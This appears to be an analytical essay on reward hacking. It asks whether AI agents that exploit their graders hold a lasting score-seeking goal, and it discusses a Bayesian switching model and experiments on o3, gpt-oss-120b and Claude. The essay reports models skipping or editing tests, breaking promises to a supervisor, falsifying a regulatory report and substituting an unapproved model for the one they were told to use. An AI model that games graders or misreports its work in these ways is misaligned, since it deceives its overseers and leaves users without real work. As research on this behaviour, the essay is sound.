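Even knowing exactly when an agent formed the intention to exploit its grader would be weak evidence of whether it has a lasting goal. An agent whose only goal is a high score may work honestly until that seems unlikely to succeed, and an agent with no such goal may start with an exploit because the prompt or a habit from training triggered it. A more informative test is to change the agent's situation, or its beliefs about the grader, and see how its behaviour changes. The most direct experiment of this kind found that reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 increasingly likely to side with its grader.

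### The argument from order

The argument has two halves. One goes from an opening plan to a persistent objective:

1. At the start of a run, the agent hasn't failed at anything, so failure can't have prompted the exploit.
2. If nothing in the run prompted the exploit, the agent must have brought the motive with it.
3. A motive that an agent brings to a task is a lasting goal, such as getting a high score.
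4. So an opening plan reveals a persistent objective.

The other half goes from a fallback to a situational rationalisation:

5. An agent with a lasting goal of scoring highly would use an exploit as soon as it knew of one.
6. An agent that falls back on an exploit worked honestly first.
7. So it had no such goal, and it made up its reason on the spot.

Step 1 is sound, but step 2 doesn't follow from it. The agent has already read the prompt and perhaps the task files, and either could lead it to an exploit. Step 3 leaves out habits, which an agent also brings with it. Step 5 is false whenever honest work is more likely to pass. Step 7 wouldn't follow even if step 5 were true, because failure could trigger a learned habit, and then the agent's stated reason would be accurate.

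### Why a constant goal can produce a fallback

Take an agent that only wants to pass, doesn't care how, and knows of an exploit from the beginning. Suppose that each honest attempt has the same unknown chance of success, θ, and that the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures, it weights each value by (1 − θ)ⁿ, so its expected chance of success on the next attempt is

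∫ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ / ∫ (1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That is 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the exploit is worth 0.3, after allowing for the risk that it fails or that someone disqualifies the result. Honest work is the better choice while the agent estimates its chance of honest success at 1/2 or 1/3, but not once a second failure lowers that estimate to 1/4. The agent then switches to the exploit solely because its estimate has fallen, with its goal unchanged.

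The same agent behaves differently if the exploit is worth more or less:

| Value of the exploit | When the agent switches |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | at once |
| 0.4 | after the first failure |
| 0.3 | after the second failure |
| 0.15 | after the fifth failure |

The same goal therefore makes the exploit the opening plan in the first row and a fallback in the other three. When the agent switches also depends on its initial confidence. If it had already succeeded three times at similar work, it would start with an expected chance of success of 4/5 and, with the exploit worth 0.3, would not switch to the exploit until the ninth failure.

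The calculation is greatly simplified. Real attempts aren't interchangeable, and the agent may learn from a failed test how to fix the problem, so its chances can rise after a failure. The calculation also assumes that the agent compares the exploit with only one more honest attempt. If further attempts had no downside and the exploit stayed available, the agent would do better to exploit the grader only after using up its honest attempts.

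Switching earlier makes sense again if each attempt takes time that the agent values. Suppose that time is worth 0.2. After n failures, trying once more before exploiting the grader gains 0.7/(n + 2) on average, because success is worth 0.7 more than the exploit. That gain is 0.23 after one failure but 0.18 after two, which is less than the time is worth, so the agent still switches after the second failure. Nobody has shown that language models calculate anything like this, but the example is enough to refute step 5.

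A published case follows the same pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular account to access an older model, GPT-3.5, but found that the account had run out of credit. Claude acknowledged that the task required GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer tested only the outputs, and searched online for a free model to use instead. The obstacle came first, but Claude's reasoning was about what the scorer would check. A coder would class this as a fallback, though it is also compatible with a goal that Claude had from the start.

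A persistent objective of scoring well doesn't have to lead to exploits. METR pays people who attempt its tasks based on their scores, and it knows of only one who used the kind of exploit that models use, though a few cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late. Most of these people presumably wanted the money but also cared about how they earned it. An agent could likewise have a persistent objective but also have other motives that keep it from using exploits until it gets stuck.

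### How an agent without a lasting goal can open with an exploit

The simplest cause of a plan to exploit the grader from the start is the prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses several versions of a prompt for coding agents. One asks the agent to exploit the grader at every opportunity to help researchers find weaknesses in their training environments. Another tells the agent that its only goal is to pass the grading script. Either instruction can lead an agent to form a plan before its first action, even if it has no goal of its own. Even the neutral version describes exploits that models have used during training, so an agent might mention one immediately because it has just read about it.

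A task's format can have a similar effect without any instruction. METR thinks its evaluations probably resemble environments where developers train models to get high scores more than those where they train models to follow people's intentions. If so, a visible scoring function and a number to improve could be enough to trigger behaviour that training rewarded in such settings. This would fit both o3's opening plans on METR's fine-tuning task and its very low exploit rate on the broader HCAST set. A persistent objective would fit both results too, because an agent that can read the whole scoring function has a better chance of exploiting it.

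A model may also have memorised a particular exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as skipped. It could do this without any wider drive to get rewards. If it learned to do this whenever it saw a certain kind of test file, the exploit would appear in its first few steps, and it might well announce the exploit beforehand.

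### Commitment within a run and goals across runs

"It intended the exploit from the start" can mean that the agent had committed itself to an exploit in this run, or that it had a goal it would bring to any run. The philosopher Michael Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* helps to separate the two. It describes people as planners who often decide in advance what to do, sometimes by choosing between options they find equally attractive. In that case, their plan, rather than their desires, explains why they go on to pursue one option and ignore the other.

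In the theory that Bratman (1987) went on to develop, intentions are parts of larger, incomplete plans. They control conduct, they resist reconsideration, and they set problems about means, since someone who intends to fly home on Sunday has to work out how to get to the airport. Researchers could look for the same features in an agent's run. In version A of the invented example, the agent wrote at step 2 that it would look for a way to get full marks without a complete function:

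| Feature | In version A | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Controls conduct | the agent skips the tests at step 17, as planned | rerun the agent from just before and just after it states the plan, and compare exploit rates |
| Resists reconsideration | the plan survives while the agent works on a real function | give the agent a useful hint for the honest task after step 2, and see whether it keeps the plan |
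| Sets problems of means | the agent looks for a loophole in the scoring script at step 4 | check whether later reasoning is about how to exploit the grader or still about whether to |

The second feature is a matter of degree. A sensible person drops a plan when the reasons against it become strong enough, so an agent that switched to honest work after a very good hint might still have had a real intention. An agent that dropped its plan at the slightest change probably never had one.

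An exploit can also be intentional without a prior plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson's early view was that when we state the intention with which someone acts, we redescribe the action in terms of the person's reason for it rather than report a separate mental state. The agent in version C acted intentionally in this sense. It saw a loophole and used it because it thought doing so would give full marks immediately.

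Passing all three tests would show that the agent was committed to the exploit within that run, but not that it had a goal across runs. A person who intends to catch the nine o'clock train will set an alarm and look up the platform, but the intention ends once they board. Conversely, the agent in the switching calculation has a constant goal but doesn't intend to exploit the grader until its second failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days working out how to achieve an end, which is good evidence of commitment but doesn't show what they would have done on another task.

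A model can have a persistent objective without plotting across episodes. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* contrasts a model that cares only about reward in its current training episode with one that cares about reward for a larger "self", such as every model that shares its weights. The first would bring the same goal to every episode but would have no reason to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in the next. It would still have a persistent objective in the sense used here, because it would have the goal before it encountered each exploit.

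### The case for a learned switch rule

The argument from order leaves out the possibility that the model learned a rule to try honest repairs first and switch to an exploit if they fail. Training can teach this rule without the model ever representing a score as something worth having. The rule explains fallbacks at least as well as the idea that the model made up its reason. If the model writes that three attempts have failed and that it will skip the tests, it may be giving the real trigger.

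A switch rule can also explain why a model exploits graders on some tasks and not on others, which EleutherAI suspects Qwen 3 models do. The exploits of a model with a strong general objective of scoring high should depend less on whether it has seen a similar problem.

The rule explains new and elaborate exploits less well. Training seems unlikely to have rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for identifying BrowseComp and decrypting its answers in just that way. One could broaden the rule so that a stuck model looks for any other way to satisfy whatever checks its answer. But a model with this rule would choose actions for their effect on the checker in situations it had never met, which is very close to having a goal that becomes active after failure. Whether to call it a rule or a goal then matters less than how widely it applies and what changes the model's behaviour.

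### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations come apart more clearly when researchers change the task. The table gives the most likely response under each one, assuming that everything else stays the same:

| Change | Persistent objective | Learned switch rule | Situational rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit becomes cheaper or safer | exploits move earlier, in some cases to the start | exploits still come mostly after failure | exploits become more common wherever they are convenient, and the stated reasons change to match |
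| Someone blocks the exploit | the agent looks for another, or works honestly if that now offers a better chance | the agent retries the trained exploit or a close variant | the agent drops the exploit unless another is close at hand |
| The task offers an honest exit | the agent ignores it, unless it expects the grader to reward it | the agent takes it if training has tied being stuck to stopping | the agent often takes it, because it is easy to justify |
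| The grader's preferences change | behaviour follows the new preferences, even where there is no loophole | the rule stays the same until further training changes it | behaviour changes little unless the new preferences supply a handy reason |

The predictions for situational rationalisation are the least secure because it is mainly a claim about where the model's stated reason came from. Something else must have caused the exploit, and that could even be a switch rule, with the model adding its own explanation.

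In the first row, timing is again a useful clue if we look at whether it changes. In the switching calculation, raising the exploit's value from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the exploit from after the second failure to the start of the run. Under a fixed rule, the timing would stay the same. Roth and colleagues made exploits easier or harder to find in their games and measured how often models used them. This test would also need to record when each exploit began and hold the agent's knowledge of it constant.

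*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* copied a model that had learned three exploits and continued training the copies with two of them blocked. Sixty training steps later, the exploit that still worked made up 85–91% of all exploits in each copy. The model's explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. This looks like a model with a goal switching to whichever method still achieves it, but training was still rewarding whichever exploit worked, so a model with only habits would probably have ended up behaving in much the same way. A better test would block the exploit without further training.

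Giving GPT-5 and o3 an honest way to stop sharply reduced their exploits on impossible tasks. This counts against a simple desire to pass, since an agent that stops gives up its chance of passing. But a model might also stop because it thinks the grader rewards stopping. To test this, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards.

### How far the order moves the odds

Some invented numbers show why the order by itself settles little. Suppose that each explanation gives the following probabilities for the kind of exploit in a run that contains one:

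| Kind of exploit | Persistent objective | Learned switch rule | Situational rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening plan | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fallback | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Opportunistic | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The switch rule gets a 0.15 probability of an opening plan because a prompt or a memorised trick can produce one even in a model whose exploits usually follow failure. If the three explanations start out equally likely, an opening plan raises the probability of a persistent objective from 33% to 54% (0.35 out of 0.65), and a fallback lowers it from 33% to 27% (0.40 out of 1.50).

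The result depends on how often agents without a lasting goal form opening plans. If that rate were 0.05 instead of 0.15, one opening plan would raise the probability of a lasting goal to 78%. Nobody has measured this rate, so any confident conclusion from an opening plan depends largely on a guess about it.

Repeating the same task adds little evidence about whether an agent has a persistent objective, because if the format of the task set off the first opening plan, it probably set off the others too. Ten opening plans would favour a persistent objective over either rival explanation by almost 5,000 to 1, but only if they were independent evidence. The 16 opening plans in 20 runs of o3 on METR's unmodified fine-tuning task show that the behaviour is reliable there, but they are barely better evidence of its cause than two or three would be. Ten opening plans on ten very different tasks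 would be much better evidence.

Suppose researchers change what the model believes about the grader and its behaviour shifts sharply to match. If the chance of this shift is 0.8 under a persistent objective and 0.1 under each of the other explanations, observing it raises the probability of a persistent objective from 33% to 80%. Taking the order into account as well changes that to 90% if the model planned the exploit at the start and 74% if it adopted the exploit after repeated failure, so the order makes a much smaller difference than the experiment.

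### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran an experiment of this kind to measure reward-seeking. They define this as how far a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the experiment had to create a conflict between the two.

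Telling the model about the disagreement in the prompt doesn't work well, because the model may not believe it, or may realize it is being tested and act accordingly. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different things, took this for a test, and sided with the user. So Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as fact. The documents describe what various parties want but never show a model acting on it, since the model might otherwise just imitate the behaviour.

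They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. For instance, one copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

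A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The grader must be set against another party because, when the documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models often concluded that other parties shared it. A shift towards the grader's style could then have been an attempt to please users.

The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The experiment also used two other style choices, single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors, to check that the result didn't depend on list comprehensions. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents.

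To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. With list comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader disagreed with users. The method worked less well on the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it also favours their method.

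They then tested four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

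A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The agent could finish its task only with a certain tool, and it could get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

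| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore left its behaviour about the same, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

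This is much better evidence of a persistent objective than any opening plan. The style choices involved no loophole or failed attempt, so a narrow habit of skipping tests when stuck can't explain them. An on-the-spot excuse can't easily explain them either, because the two copies had the same task and differed only in what they had learned beforehand. The result shows that o3's training produced a general tendency to do what the grader rewards, at least on these tasks.

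The same tendency appeared in two models that Redwood Research had separately trained on coding tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, warns that neither reward-seeking nor exploiting a grader implies the other, since a model can follow a narrow habit without thinking about rewards and can seek rewards through good behaviour.

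### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment didn't measure when exploits begin. It also used checkpoints without safety training, while METR tested an early version of o3 and the one OpenAI released. The results therefore don't directly explain o3's opening plans on METR's task. Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, unlike the long runs in which agents have time to fail repeatedly and search for loopholes.

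The method has its own weaknesses. The documents might be more convincing about one party than another, although this wouldn't explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same documents. This training could also change the model in unintended ways. Models sometimes failed to recall the new claims during a task, and the team had to adjust the method repeatedly to get consistent results. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek rewards or that the documents didn't work.

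Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them. They concluded that neither explained the rise. The gaps between the other parties changed little, which supports this conclusion. Better recall should have widened those gaps too if the model's behavior depended on those parties' wishes.

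The method also doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Either motive would produce the same gap. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, since a model may think about graders in coding environments but not in ordinary conversation. A goal can therefore persist through a whole run, and through thousands of similar runs, but be absent on other kinds of task.

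Researchers could adapt the method to study order. They could teach one copy of a model that graders accept any submission that passes, and another that graders reject exploits and reward honest reports of failure. They would also teach each copy that users want the opposite of what its graders want. They could then give both copies METR's fine-tuning task and compare the first text each one writes. If plans to exploit the grader disappeared from the opening text only when the model believed that graders reject exploits, its beliefs about the grader would be a likely cause of those plans. If both copies opened with the same exploit, a memorised response to the task would be more likely.

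### Do models seek scores, or have they learned habits?

Researchers who have seen much of the same behaviour disagree about how to describe it. 80,000 Hours argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) is more cautious, calling current misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but saying that it increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, a family of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one possible target in this family and that others are about as plausible. An opening plan to get full marks would be consistent with several of these targets.

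The AI researcher Alex Turner disagrees in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He distinguishes an AI that tries to increase its reward signal for its own sake from one that finds unintended ways to satisfy a task's specification, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He thinks nearly everything people call reward hacking is the second kind. Rewards shape how a model thinks during training, but that doesn't necessarily make reward the trained model's goal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

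Turner also doubts that written reasoning can decide the matter. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It might also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. An early mention of the score therefore doesn't prove that the model has a goal, even if it accurately predicts what the model does next.

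One respondent to Turner agrees that o3 is not a pure reward optimiser but argues that it does, in a weak sense, want to "solve the task". It sometimes does strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded, and what it counts as solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The respondent suggests that this wish is probably limited to certain kinds of coding work. Both sides expect behaviour that depends on context, and they disagree about whether to call it wanting, not about the evidence.

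In another reply, a commenter points to the agent that overwrote a timer so that its program appeared to take no time. This looks like tampering with the reward itself, and the commenter wonders whether Turner's distinction is a natural one. A third participant answers that the timer is an input to the reward calculation, much like a camera, so the agent interfered with what the grader measured and not with the reward signal. On that view, even a plan made at the start to tamper with a timer wouldn't show that a model wants reward as such, though it could still show that the model persistently aims for a good result.

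In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one participant argues that only a model close to seeking reward in the current episode would behave as the tested model did. The discussion also includes a concession that researchers can't yet tell whether a real model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Turner has since moved some way towards the opposing view. He once argued that models wouldn't come to seek reward because they wouldn't know about it early in training. He now accepts that language models learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a model that both tries to influence the reward signal itself and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

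Højmark and colleagues' results don't refute that prediction. In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader rewards honesty, which resembles the first part of what Turner describes. But the experiment didn't test whether the model would try to influence the reward signal itself. In the style experiments, following the grader had no downside for the model. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that the model's behaviour came only from narrow habits, because it changed its coding style and its honesty to suit a grader it had only read about.
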